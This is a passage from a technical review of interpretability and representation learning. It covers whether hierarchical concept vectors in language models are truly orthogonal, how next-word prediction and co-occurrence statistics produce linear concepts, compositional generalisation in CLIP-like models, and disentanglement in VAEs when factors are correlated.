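blegg · lant = 1/3, blegg · blegg = 1/3

and so blegg · (lant − blegg) = 0, exactly as the theorem predicts for a true hierarchy. (The scaling matters: with the sum of the three vectors instead of their average, the result would be 1 − 3 = −2.) The words "blegg" and "lant" mean nothing, and the calculation never used the model's original vectors.

Gemma 2B has about 256,000 tokens and only 2,048 dimensions, so whitening cannot make all its word vectors perpendicular. But random vectors in 2,048 dimensions have a typical cosine of only 0.02, so the made-up hierarchy would still approximately pass the test.

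The example of joy and sadness is weaker than the other two because the theory does not predict that opposites have opposite vectors. The vector for sadness separates sad words from all other words, so "bliss" and "cupboard" should both have a reading of zero along it. The opposition appears in the difference v_sadness − v_joy, which can steer a model toward either emotion. A reading of zero along the sadness vector does not show how joy and sadness are related.

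### Random parents and shuffled vectors

A later version of the paper by Park and colleagues adds three controls. The first replaced each category's parent with a randomly chosen category. With these random parents, the cosine between the parent and the child-minus-parent difference was far from zero, and Park and colleagues conclude that the orthogonality is not merely a by-product of high dimension.

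A random parent gives a value far from zero precisely because most vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, gives the formula. If parent p and child c both have length 1 and their cosine is ρ, then

p · (c − p) = ρ − 1 and ‖c − p‖ = √(2 − 2ρ)

and dividing one by the other gives

cos(p, c − p) = −√((1 − ρ)/2)

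For unrelated vectors, ρ is about 0 and the result is about −0.71. The test would therefore fail badly if all category vectors were merely orthogonal to one another, so the control rules out the simplest form of the objection. It does not rule out the made-up hierarchy of bleggs, where parent and child overlap because they share a token.

The second control addresses that case. Park and colleagues shuffled the vectors among the words and repeated the whole estimation. "Mammal" might then consist of the vectors for "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and "animal" of those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond". The orthogonality remained, so the test cannot distinguish a meaningful hierarchy from a meaningless one when one category's words are a subset of another's. They explain this with the same calculation as for the bleggs, using random vectors in place of exactly perpendicular ones.

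The third control estimated each category from its own random 70% of the words, which broke the link between the two sets of words. The real vectors still had cosines near zero, while the shuffled ones had cosines of about −0.2, roughly ten times the typical magnitude for random vectors in 2,048 dimensions.

A short calculation explains the −0.2. Suppose the shuffled word vectors are perpendicular with squared length d, the parent has N words, and we average the sampled vectors. The parent's squared length is then d/(0.7N), because averaging over fewer words leaves more noise. Its dot product with the child is only d/N, because the two samples share fewer words. The parent's dot product with the difference vector, child minus parent, is therefore negative. The cosine between the parent and this difference vector is about −0.24 if the child has half the parent's words and −0.19 if it has a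 third. The effect is small with real vectors, because words in a category have features in common that appear across different samples.

This answers two of the objection's demonstrations. Nonsense categories and untrained vectors both amount to assigning vectors to words at random, and independent samples distinguish a random assignment from a real one. WordNet's categories therefore correspond to something in the trained vectors, which the readings of held-out words had already supported.

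This does not show that the orthogonality reflects a hierarchy. Suppose we combined mammals, musical instruments and vegetables into one arbitrary category. If the three groups have the same number of words, and their average vectors are perpendicular and equally long, the calculation for the bleggs applies with groups in place of tokens, so each group's difference from the combined category is orthogonal to the combined category. Independent samples would barely change this, because each group's average is stable across samples. An arbitrary category could therefore pass even the strictest of the three controls.

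The similarity between siblings is better evidence for a hierarchy than the orthogonality that gave the theorem its name. The three unrelated groups have cosines of zero with one another, while mammal and bird should share the component for "animal" and so have a clearly positive cosine. Park and colleagues compared the cosines between all pairs of noun categories with distances in WordNet. Siblings were similar in the real vectors but nearly orthogonal after shuffling. Parents and children still overlapped after shuffling because they shared words.

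The controls also leave the role of whitening unsettled. The pattern disappears without whitening, which fits the objection as well as it fits the theory, since the theory predicts orthogonality only under the causal inner product.

### A model built only from word co-occurrence

Even if the pattern reflects real relations between words, it may come from the statistics of text rather than from a model's need to steer "animal" and "mammal" separately. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) derives the pattern from those statistics.

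They counted how often pairs of nouns appear within 16 words of each other in English Wikipedia, giving closer pairs more weight. If P_ij is the probability of a pair and P_i and P_j are the probabilities of its words, the statistic

M_ij = 2(P_ij − P_i P_j) / (P_ij + P_i P_j)

is zero when the words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive when they do so more often. On average it falls rapidly as the distance between two words in the WordNet hierarchy grows, roughly as 1.967 × exp(−1.235 × distance). Nava and Wyart then built word vectors whose dot products follow this formula. The vectors depend only on distances in the hierarchy, so they contain no information about how a language model uses a word.

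A hierarchy of three words is enough to see the effect. "Animal" is one step from "mammal" and one from "bird", which are two steps from each other. The formula gives dot products of 1.967 for a word with itself, 0.572 at one step and 0.166 at two. Taking the average of all three word vectors as the category "animal",

animal · animal = (3 × 1.967 + 4 × 0.572 + 2 × 0.166)/9 ≈ 0.947

animal · mammal = (1.967 + 0.572 + 0.166)/3 ≈ 0.902

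The projection of the mammal vector onto the animal vector is almost as long as the animal vector itself, so the difference between the two vectors is almost perpendicular to the animal vector, with a cosine of about −0.04. With an unrelated parent vector of the same length, the cosine would be about −0.57.

Nava and Wyart ran the full test of Park and colleagues, including the independent 70% samples, on their artificial vectors and on Gemma 2B. In both cases, the cosines were concentrated near zero for true parents and far from zero for random ones, though they were more spread out for the artificial vectors. The artificial vectors were only approximately orthogonal even though their construction contains no noise, so small departures from zero in a language model need not be errors in an otherwise perfect arrangement.

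The account also predicts that the main axes of variation among the words of a hierarchy should divide it from coarse to fine. In a hierarchy of organisms, one axis should separate plants from animals, and the next two should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Nava and Wyart sampled 15-word hierarchies from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each starting word, and compared the predicted axes with those of Gemma's output vectors. The agreement was well above that for shuffled vectors, and also above a stricter baseline in which they shuffled only the 15 vectors within each hierarchy and so kept every similarity among them. The agreement did not depend on whitening. In the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the agreement was much weaker but still above the baselines.

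Words that are close in meaning occur together more often, and vectors that reproduce those frequencies will show orthogonality between a category and its refinements. This orthogonality is therefore not evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. Nava and Wyart also conclude that such geometry may be useful to a model but "is not driven by" its use. Their experiments do not establish this, because they show that co-occurrence is a sufficient cause, not the only one. Their theory does not cover training a language model to predict the next word from its whole context.

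The arrangement can be useful for steering whether training favoured it or it came from the statistics of text, because in either case a vector for "animal" can affect mammals and birds alike. Park and colleagues suggest that interpretability methods could represent "animal" and "mammal minus animal" separately, instead of looking for two overlapping features.

### Categories that share no examples

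In all these tests, the words of a subcategory also belong to its parent. Gangloff's study of mathematical concepts removes this overlap. A language model wrote a separate set of texts for each concept, so a text about trees was not also used as an example of graphs, although every tree is a graph. Each concept's vector came from the average activation at the last token of its texts, in several open models trained for reasoning or mathematics.

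With the estimator of Park and colleagues, the cosine between a parent and the child-minus-parent difference was −0.67 to −0.68, compared with −0.70 for random parents. By Gangloff's formula, these correspond to cosines of about 0.1 between child and parent and 0.02 between random pairs. Related concepts were therefore slightly similar, but the difference was far from orthogonal to the parent, contrary to the prediction. The absence of shared examples is a likely reason, but this test also differed in using inner activations instead of output vectors, and most of its concepts have names of several tokens.

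The vectors reflected how closely two mathematical structures are related, but not which includes the other. Simple word statistics from the texts captured this closeness at least as well. After Gangloff removed what those statistics explained, the vectors no longer reflected how closely the structures are related. Yet a probe on the same models' activations could tell whether an object is an instance of a structure, while a probe on word statistics could not. The models therefore represent some facts about inclusion that the angles between these vectors do not reveal.

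*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) finds that, in inner layers, the parent is nearly orthogonal to the child-minus-parent difference. Their cosine is about 0 when averaged over layers and WordNet pairs, while the average cosine between child and parent is about 0.72. Two siblings' differences from their parent have a cosine of about −0.30, instead of the 0 in the example with mammals and birds.

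If the parent vector is the average of its children's vectors, that would account for the last two figures. The children's differences from the parent then sum to zero, so their average dot product with the parent is zero in any geometry. With four children placed symmetrically, any two differences have a cosine of −1/3. A mean cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence of orthogonality when the parent is built from its children. The values for individual children are more informative, because large positive and negative values can average to zero.

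### Baselines for a claim of orthogonality

A cosine near zero needs to be compared with the value the same procedure would give if the proposed explanation were false. For two separate concept vectors, the value expected by chance is close to zero. For a parent and a child-minus-parent difference, it can be −0.71 if the vectors are unrelated, 0 if they share all their examples, or about −0.2 if they share some. Each baseline requires repeating the whole procedure, including the whitening and the estimation of the vectors.

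| Baseline | What it tests | Result for WordNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random parent | Whether any two categories would pass | Far from zero |
| Shuffled word vectors | Whether shared words are enough | Near zero, like the real vectors |
| Shuffled vectors, independent samples | Whether the words of a category have anything in common | About −0.2, with real vectors near zero |
| No whitening | Whether the result depends on the inner product | Orthogonality disappears |
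| Vectors built from co-occurrence | Whether text statistics are enough | Near zero, like the real vectors |
| Arbitrary unions of real categories | Whether the larger category has to mean anything | Not among the published controls |

The last baseline would take little compute, since it needs only the existing category vectors and a random grouping of them. If real parent categories and random groupings gave similar cosines, orthogonality would be evidence for the lower-level categories but not for the hierarchy above them.

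For claims about intervention, the spread of results across word pairs matters as much as the mean. The baseline for these claims is a random vector of the same length, tested on words not used to estimate the concept vectors.

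## Why training can produce orthogonal concepts

Chance, whitening and shared examples can make concept directions look orthogonal, but ordinary training may also make them orthogonal. The arguments for this start from next-word prediction, word statistics, and the ability to recognise new combinations of familiar concepts. Each argument depends on assumptions that real models only partly satisfy.

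### Next-word prediction

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) models language with hidden yes-or-no concepts. Each word corresponds to one value for every concept, so two words can differ in exactly one concept. A context fixes some concepts and leaves the others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender. The fixed concepts alone determine the probabilities of the next word. The model learns these probabilities through dot products λ · γ(y) between a context vector λ and a word vector γ(y), as in the last layer of a language model.

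Suppose that a context fixing nothing gives "king" a probability of 0.4, "queen" 0.1, "man" 0.2 and "woman" 0.3. A context that fixes royalty rules out the last two, which leaves 0.8 and 0.2. The odds between "king" and "queen" are 4 to 1 in both cases. If the model has learned these probabilities exactly, then

(γ("queen") − γ("king")) · (λ_royal − λ_open) = 0

so the reading direction for gender is orthogonal to the writing direction for royalty. Jiang and colleagues state the theorem for concepts with no chain of statistical dependence between them. In this example, however, it holds even though the concepts are correlated: 80% of the royal probability belongs to the male word, compared with 40% of the rest.

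Correlation between concepts can also prevent a concept from having a single reading direction. In the open context, the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are −1.39 and those of "woman" over "man" are 0.41. The vector difference between "queen" and "king" therefore cannot point the same way as the one between "woman" and "man", so gender has no single reading direction. If the concepts were independent, the two log-odds would be equal and this obstacle would disappear.

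Gradient descent can still align the differences approximately. After a context that fixes the gender as female, every male word should have a probability of zero. The model can approach zero only by making dot products larger and larger, so γ("queen") − γ("king") and γ("woman") − γ("man") both keep growing along the direction that best separates female contexts from male ones. This growth eventually outweighs finite discrepancies such as the one between −1.39 and 0.41.

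The same process aligns reading directions with writing directions. In a simplified version with two vectors u and v and the loss L = exp(−u · v), one training step of size η gives

u ← u + ηLv, v ← v + ηLu

The sum u + v grows by a factor of 1 + ηL, while the difference u − v shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηL, so the two vectors turn towards each other and their cosine approaches 1. Gender's reading direction is orthogonal to royalty's writing direction, so if each concept's reading and writing directions coincide, the two reading directions are also orthogonal.

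Gradient descent therefore tends toward coordinates in which each concept's reading and writing directions coincide, so ordinary angles are meaningful. However, the proof covers one concept at a time and assumes a simplified loss and starting vectors that are orthogonal and equally long. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledge that the reading and writing directions may not match perfectly in a real model, and that words may not correspond one-to-one to settings of the concepts, since synonyms can share the same setting.

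Simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions closely matched the theory. The mean cosine was at least 0.97 both between word differences for the same concept and between word differences and context differences. Different concepts were nearly orthogonal even when they depended on each other. With fewer dimensions than concepts, as in real language models, the concepts remained reasonably linear but could not all be orthogonal.

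Jiang and colleagues tested the 27 concepts from Park and colleagues in LLaMA-2 and again found their directions nearly orthogonal. This is weak evidence, because random directions in 4,096 dimensions are also nearly orthogonal. The paper's comparison of reading and writing directions is more informative, because the two would not align by chance. Jiang and colleagues estimated writing directions for language from translated sentences. The French–Spanish direction aligned better with related word-pair directions than with unrelated ones, though less closely than in the simulations.

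### Word statistics

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar geometry from co-occurrence counts, without modelling next-word prediction. It describes each word i by attributes α_ik, each either +1 or −1 (for example, royal or not royal). Its main assumption is that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. The ratio of a word pair's actual frequency to the frequency expected by chance is then a product with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, the factor is 1 + s_k if the two words have the same value of attribute k and 1 − s_k if they do not.

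Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

log [P_ij / (P_i P_j)] = constant + Σ r_k α_ik α_jk, with r_k = ½ log[(1 + s_k)/(1 − s_k)]

Apart from the constant, the dot products of the following word vectors reproduce it exactly:

w_i = (√r₁ α_i1, √r₂ α_i2, …)

Changing one attribute changes one coordinate, so the step from "man" to "king" equals the step from "woman" to "queen", and the steps for royalty and gender are orthogonal. Here a single set of vectors must reproduce the dot products, which fixes every angle. Next-word prediction uses separate vectors for contexts and words, so reproducing the dot products does not fix the angles.

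The concepts are orthogonal only if the attributes don't interact. Suppose royal words occur unusually often near male words, which adds ε(α_i1 α_j2 + α_i2 α_j1) to the sum. The cosine between the steps for the two attributes is then ε/√(r₁r₂), or about 0.23 when s₁ = 0.8, s₂ = 0.6 and ε = 0.2. Analogies still work because both royalty steps remain equal, but the concepts are no longer orthogonal.

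*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) had derived analogies from these logarithms, with explicit error terms. Korchinski and colleagues add a theory of how analogies depend on the number of dimensions and why they persist when the data changes. They tested the theory with vectors for 10,000 words from Wikipedia and a standard set of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from the logarithms solved more analogies than vectors built from the raw ratios. The theory predicts this because the raw ratios also contain components for products of attributes, which disrupt the analogies as the number of dimensions grows.

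Analogies also worked almost as well after the researchers deleted the co-occurrences of the tested pairs, such as "king" with "queen". The rest of the vocabulary carries the same pattern, as with the circle of months. In a simulation with 12 attributes, analogies still worked with only 15% of the possible words and some added noise.

None of these tests measures orthogonality. Analogies require only that the word vectors form a parallelogram, which need not be a rectangle. The evidence therefore supports consistent steps more strongly than perpendicular ones. Many words also don't fit the argument's assumptions well. For example, "bank" has several meanings, and an attribute such as "mammal" applies only to animals. *Symmetry in language statistics* restricts the argument to weakly correlated, discrete variables, which excludes continuous ones such as the time of year.

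### What new combinations require

A vision model trained on many pictures of cats on people should still recognise both the person and the cat in a picture of a person on a cat, even if it saw none during training. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) studies what the activations must look like if a model does this perfectly. Its main example is CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. The vector CLIP computes for "a photo of a person" can serve as a linear probe on images.

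They consider k concepts that can take any combination of values, and a collection of permitted training sets, each containing only some of the combinations. The model that computes the activations stays fixed, and only the probes are trained. There are three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some possible activation makes the probes report that combination.
- **Transferability:** probes trained on any permitted set classify all combinations correctly, including those they have not seen.
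- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every image.

Divisibility alone requires at least k dimensions for k yes-or-no concepts, because each combination of values needs its own region. In a plane, for example, three straight boundaries create at most seven regions, but three concepts have eight combinations. Superposition fits more concepts than dimensions only by giving up some combinations, usually those with many active features. When dimensions are scarce, helpful interference between correlated features also pushes training away from orthogonality.

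The main proposition concerns concepts with two values and linear probes trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets can be all those with 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half the total. Alternatively, they can be all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single concept. If the three requirements hold, the activation for every combination c is a sum with one part per concept,

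z_c = u_{1,c₁} + u_{2,c₂} + … + u_{k,c_k}

and the steps for different concepts are orthogonal:

(u_{i,1} − u_{i,0}) · (u_{j,1} − u_{j,0}) = 0 for i ≠ j

So for ten concepts, 20 vectors would account for all 1,024 activations. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse, that activations with this structure satisfy the requirements.

### A grid of two concepts

With two concepts, such as colour and shape, both rules permit any three of the four combinations. Suppose the activations are

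blue square = (0, 0), red square = (1, 0)

blue circle = (0.6, 0.8), red circle = (1.6, 0.8)

Each representation is the sum of a colour part and a shape part, but the cosine between the step from blue to red and the step from square to circle is 0.6.

Suppose we now train a colour probe without the red square. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the widest margin, which here lies halfway between the blue circle and the red circle. If x is the first coordinate and we scale the reading to −1 at the blue circle and +1 at the red circle, the reading is 2x − 2.2. The red square has x = 1, so its reading is −0.2 and the probe classifies it as blue.

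If both steps have length 1 and their cosine c is between 0 and 1, the reading of the omitted red square is 1 − 2c. When the red square is in the training set, its reading is always 1.

| Cosine between the steps | Reading with the red square in training | Reading without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.28 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 |

At a cosine of 0.28, the probe is correct on both seen and unseen combinations, but less confident about the unseen one. For steps of equal length, transferability therefore allows any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5, while stability requires it to be exactly zero.

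Stability also explains why the four points form a parallelogram. If each combination is left out in turn, every point is once the only training example of its colour. The only example of a class always lies on the edge of the margin, so its reading is +1 or −1. If the probe is the same every time, both red points must have a reading of +1 and both blue points −1, so the two colours lie on parallel lines. The same argument applies to shape, so the four points lie where two pairs of parallel lines cross, which are the corners of a parallelogram.

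### Tests on CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues looked for this structure in several versions of CLIP, in SigLIP (which also learns from images and text) and in DINO (which learns from images alone). They used three collections of images: simple coloured shapes, objects with varying positions and camera heights, and rendered animals against different backgrounds. Each collection has four to seven concepts and includes every combination of their values equally often. Averaging the activations of all images with a given value, such as "red", therefore cancels the contributions of the other concepts and estimates the contribution of that value.

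To measure how well these parts add up to the full activations, they kept only the dimensions that the probes use and whitened the result. Even in these dimensions, the sums explained only about 40–60% of the variance in the trained models. In a randomly initialised network, the sums explained 12–42%, depending on the collection, and every trained model exceeded the baseline for its collection.

A score of this size is also hard to interpret, because whitening gives every direction equal weight. In one of their made-up examples, the activations represent one concept additively and contain no information about the other, yet the whitened score is still 0.564. A value near 0.5 could therefore mean that all concepts are moderately additive, or that some are almost perfectly additive and others hardly at all.

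To measure orthogonality, they subtracted each concept's average and computed the mean absolute cosine between the remaining vectors. Between different concepts, it was 0.09–0.12 in trained models, much lower than the 0.32 in the untrained network. But the concepts in trained models still overlap more than random directions would, which have a mean absolute cosine of about 0.03 in 768 dimensions, a typical width for these models.

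Vectors for values of the same concept had a mean absolute cosine of 0.53–0.55, compared with 0.09–0.12 for values of different concepts. Part of this gap comes from the calculation itself. After centring, the vectors for a concept with two values always point in opposite directions, so their absolute cosine is 1, and three equally spaced vectors have an absolute cosine of 0.5. The gap was much smaller on a collection with 80 adjectives and 80 nouns, where one version of CLIP had a mean of 0.10 among nouns and 0.14 among adjectives, against 0.07 between nouns and adjectives.

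The theory also suggests that models closer to the additive structure should handle new combinations better. Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. In all three collections, models with higher additivity scores tended to be more accurate on unseen combinations, and the untrained network scored low on both measures. They show this in scatter plots but give no correlation coefficient. The trend persisted when they trained on between 0.1% and 99.9% of the combinations, though it flattened where accuracy was nearly perfect.

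This correlation does not show that additivity causes the better performance. A generally stronger model could score higher on both measures, and the additivity score depends on the directions of the trained probes. However, the trend also appeared when CLIP's text vectors replaced the probes, so probe training alone does not explain it. Changing additivity within one model while holding its other abilities fixed would be a more convincing test of causation.

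### How much the theorem depends on its premises

Stability is the most demanding premise, and Uselis and colleagues call it an idealisation. A user may care whether a model recognises a red square, but not whether its confidence would be identical after training on different examples. Without stability, perfect accuracy does not imply additivity. Uselis and colleagues construct activations that linear probes classify perfectly but whose additivity scores range from 0.32 to 0.83. They leave open how much structure approximate stability would guarantee. In the two-concept grid, at least, the change is gradual, since a small cosine c changes the reading by only 2c.

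The result applies only to activations that are read out linearly. If non-linear layers come before the final classifier, Uselis and colleagues count those layers as part of the model that produces the activations, so the theorem describes the input to the last linear step. Earlier layers could store the same concepts in a curved or overlapping form that later layers separate.

The proof also covers only concepts with two values, whereas the image collections include concepts with as many as 68. The tests use a natural extension of the formula to more values, but nobody has proved that this extended form is necessary. Uselis and colleagues found some support for it in simulations that trained activations and probes together, with up to ten concepts and 96 values each. Most runs reached an additivity score of at least 0.7, and the overlap between concepts fell as the number of concepts grew.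 These runs did not withhold combinations to test generalisation, so the structure came from ordinary classification training, without explicit pressure to generalise.

The theorem assumes a fixed model in which only the probes are retrained, so it does not explain how a model would acquire the required activations. In practice, training changes the model itself, usually on a single dataset. Under the theorem's premises, perfect generalisation would require orthogonal steps, but current models often fail on unusual combinations, so their steps need not be exactly orthogonal. Experiments on whether disentangled representations help with new combinations have also given mixed results.

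## When the factors themselves are correlated

Some researchers train networks specifically to produce disentangled representations, in which separate parts encode separate factors of variation in the data, such as an object's size, colour and position. Most early methods tried to achieve this by making the parts statistically independent. This suits artificial images in which every factor varies independently, but many real factors depend on one another. Tall people tend to have long feet, for example, although height and foot length are different properties.

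### Training for independence

The usual tool is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder computes a mean and a variance for each dimension of a short code z and draws the code at random from the resulting distribution. Its decoder then reconstructs the image x from the code. Training maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β · KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. In the second, q(z | x) is the encoder's distribution for an image and p(z) is a fixed target distribution, usually independent Gaussians. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average log-ratio of two distributions and is zero only when they are equal. An ordinary VAE has β = 1, while a β-VAE uses a larger β to push the codes more strongly towards independence.

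Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, showed that this penalty, averaged over the data, has three parts:

I(x; z) + TC(z) + Σ_j KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

The last part keeps each dimension close to its own target distribution. TC is the total correlation,

TC(z) = KL(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) q(z₂) … q(z_d))

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole data set. Total correlation is zero exactly when all the dimensions are jointly independent. For two dimensions it equals their mutual information, but it also captures dependence that no pair reveals. Two coin tosses and their XOR, for instance, have a total correlation of 1 bit.

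β-VAE multiplies all three parts by β, so it also penalises I(x; z), the information that the code carries about the image. Chen and colleagues' own method, β-TCVAE, multiplies only the total correlation. They tested it on drawings of simple shapes and on synthetic faces, where settings of β that gave a lower total correlation also gave better disentanglement. The outcome still depended on the random starting weights, and the worse half of the runs could score poorly.

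### Independence does not identify the factors

Even perfectly independent codes can mix the true factors. Suppose size and position, z₁ and z₂, are independent Gaussians with variance 1. Define

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are also Gaussian with variance 1, and they are independent because they are jointly Gaussian with covariance (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A decoder can take u₁ and u₂, undo the rotation and draw the same images, so we can't tell from the images whether the code should contain size and position or the two mixtures.

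Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, extended this argument to independent factors with any continuous distribution. Their construction has four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which gives it a uniform distribution.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussians with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
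4. Reverse the first two steps.

The rotated factors have exactly the same distribution as the originals, but each new coordinate depends on all the original factors. There are infinitely many such rotations, so a method that uses only unlabelled images cannot identify the right code. Unsupervised disentanglement is therefore impossible without further assumptions about the data and the model.

Under the theorem, a method could still work in practice if real images and network architectures happen to favour the right code. To check this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods on seven data sets. Method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels.

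They also found that stronger penalties usually made the sampled codes less correlated but made the encoder's means, which researchers normally use as the representation, more correlated. The noise that the encoder adds can produce a gap between the two correlations, because it is independent across dimensions and so increases their variances without changing the covariance between them. If two dimensions have identical means with variance 0.01 and separate noise with variance 0.99, the means have a correlation of 1 and the sampled codes have a correlation of 0.01.

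### The information that two parts must share

With correlated factors, independence becomes the wrong target even when every image has labels. Suppose one part of a representation, Z₁, determines factor A, and another part, Z₂, determines factor B. Then

I(Z₁; Z₂) ≥ I(A; B)

The proof uses conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | W), which is the information that X and Y give about each other once W is known. It is never negative. Because Z₁ determines A, we can split what Z₁ reveals about Z₂ into what A reveals and what Z₁ adds:

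I(Z₁; Z₂) = I(A; Z₂) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | A)

Z₂ determines B, so the first term splits in the same way:

I(A; Z₂) = I(A; B) + I(A; Z₂ | B)

Putting the two together gives

I(Z₁; Z₂) = I(A; B) + I(A; Z₂ | B) + I(Z₁; Z₂ | A)

and since the last two terms cannot be negative, I(A; B) is a floor.

Take two binary factors that are each 0 or 1 with equal probability and agree 80% of the time. Their mutual information is

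I(A; B) = 0.8 log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 log₂(0.1/0.25) ≈ 0.28 bits

Any two parts that determine these factors must share at least 0.28 bits of information. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) state in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* that if training forces the parts to be independent when the factors are dependent, at least one part must lose information about its own factor.

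The loss can be large. If Z₁ still determines A and Z₂ is independent of Z₁, then Z₂ can carry at most 0.72 of the 1 bit needed to specify B. Any prediction of B from Z₂ must be 1 equally often whether A is 0 or 1. But B is 1 in 80% of cases when A is 1 and in 20% when A is 0, so the prediction is at most 70% accurate. Z₁, the part reserved for A, predicts B with 80% accuracy.

The representation as a whole can still keep all the information about both factors. Let Z₁ be A, and let Z₂ indicate whether A and B agree. Z₁ and Z₂ are independent and together determine both factors, but Z₂ alone gives no information about B. A training method that rewards both independence and accurate reconstruction may well produce a code like this.

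### Models trained on correlated factors

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, prove a related result for VAEs. If the true factors are dependent but the latent variables are independent under the target distribution p(z), a model that matches the data perfectly must have an entangled code. For example, a decoder with independent inputs for height and foot length would generate tall people with small feet far more often than they occur in the data.

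They tested this by training 4,260 models on artificial images with known factors. In each data set they correlated one pair of factors, sampling their values with probability proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − αc₂)² / 2σ²)

where α puts the two factors on the same scale and a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. For 2,880 of the models they used the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues. The table shows how hard it was to separate the correlated pair in the resulting codes, with higher scores meaning more entanglement.

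| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation | Other pairs at σ = 0.2 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object size and viewing angle (Shapes3D) | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Orientation and horizontal position (dSprites) | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Two movements of a robot arm (MPI3D) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

In all three data sets, the two correlated factors became harder to separate as their correlation grew, but the effect was large only in Shapes3D. There, when the correlation was strong, one code dimension typically encoded the main trend, in which size and angle increase together, and another encoded departures from it. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem. This may explain why Chen and colleagues, using such a score in a small test, had found that β-TCVAE could still disentangle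 correlated face poses.

An entangled code can still handle new combinations of factor values. Träuble and colleagues tested a strongly entangled Shapes3D model on combinations of size and angle that had essentially zero probability in training, and it reconstructed them correctly. The two entangled dimensions formed a tilted grid, and the codes for the new combinations extended that grid beyond the training data.

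Because the grid is tilted but not scrambled, a linear map can straighten it. Träuble and colleagues used 100 labelled images to fit a linear regression from the two entangled dimensions to the true factors. This lowered the entanglement score from 0.38 to 0.17 for the strongest correlation and from 0.26 to 0.10 for the next strongest. Using 10,000 labels lowered the first score only slightly more, to 0.15. This correction can fail when a factor has no natural order, such as colour, or when the correlation spreads over more than two dimensions.

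Training on pairs of images that differ in one factor worked even better, although nobody told the model which factor had changed. The resulting codes were often perfectly disentangled, even though the factors were correlated in the pairs too. Neighbouring video frames might supply such pairs in practice, but no one can collect them for a factor like foot length, which is fixed for a given person.

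### Independence given the attributes

Funke and colleagues propose a weaker goal that is compatible with the floor. They require Z₁ and Z₂ to be independent among examples with the same value of A, and also among examples with the same value of B:

I(Z₁; Z₂ | A) = 0 and I(Z₁; Z₂ | B) = 0

By the proof above, if each part determines its factor, these conditions hold exactly when I(Z₁; Z₂) equals I(A; B). Conditional independence therefore removes all and only the shared information that the factors do not account for.

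Their simplest experiment has two Gaussian factors with a correlation of 0.8, each observed with noise. They compared three linear models: one trained only to predict the factors, one whose parts also had to be independent, and one whose parts had to be conditionally independent.

| Requirement on the parts | Variance explained, correlation 0.8 | Variance explained, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 87.6% |
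| Independence | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| Conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% |

The unconstrained model estimates the first factor as 0.81x₁ + 0.14x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the noisy observations. It uses the second observation to compensate for noise in the first, which helps only while the factors are correlated. The conditionally independent model uses only the factor's own observation. It performs one percentage point worse on the training distribution, but its performance does not drop when the correlation disappears.

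For images, the researchers cannot compute the conditional mutual information directly, so they train a second network to detect dependence. They select examples that share a value of one attribute, then swap the other parts of the code among them. If the parts are conditionally independent, the swapped codes look like the originals. The second network learns to tell swapped codes from originals, while the encoder is trained to make them indistinguishable.

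They applied the method to photographs of celebrities, chosen so that most of the men were smiling and most of the women were not, with a correlation of 0.8 between being male and smiling. The table shows the share of wrong predictions on new images with the same correlation.

| Group | Labels only | Independence | Conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% | 24% | 9% |
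| Smiling men (common) | 5% | 28% | 9% |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% | 11% | 19% |
| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% | 26% | 25% |

Whether conditional independence is worthwhile depends on where the model will be used. If all four groups were equally frequent, the average error would be about 23% with labels only, 22% with independence and 16% with conditional independence. If instead the two common groups each made up 45% of the images, as a correlation of 0.8 would suggest, the figures would be about 8%, 25% and 10%. Compared with using labels only, conditional independence makes predictions slightly worse on average while the correlation persists, but it produces fewer errors on the unusual cases.

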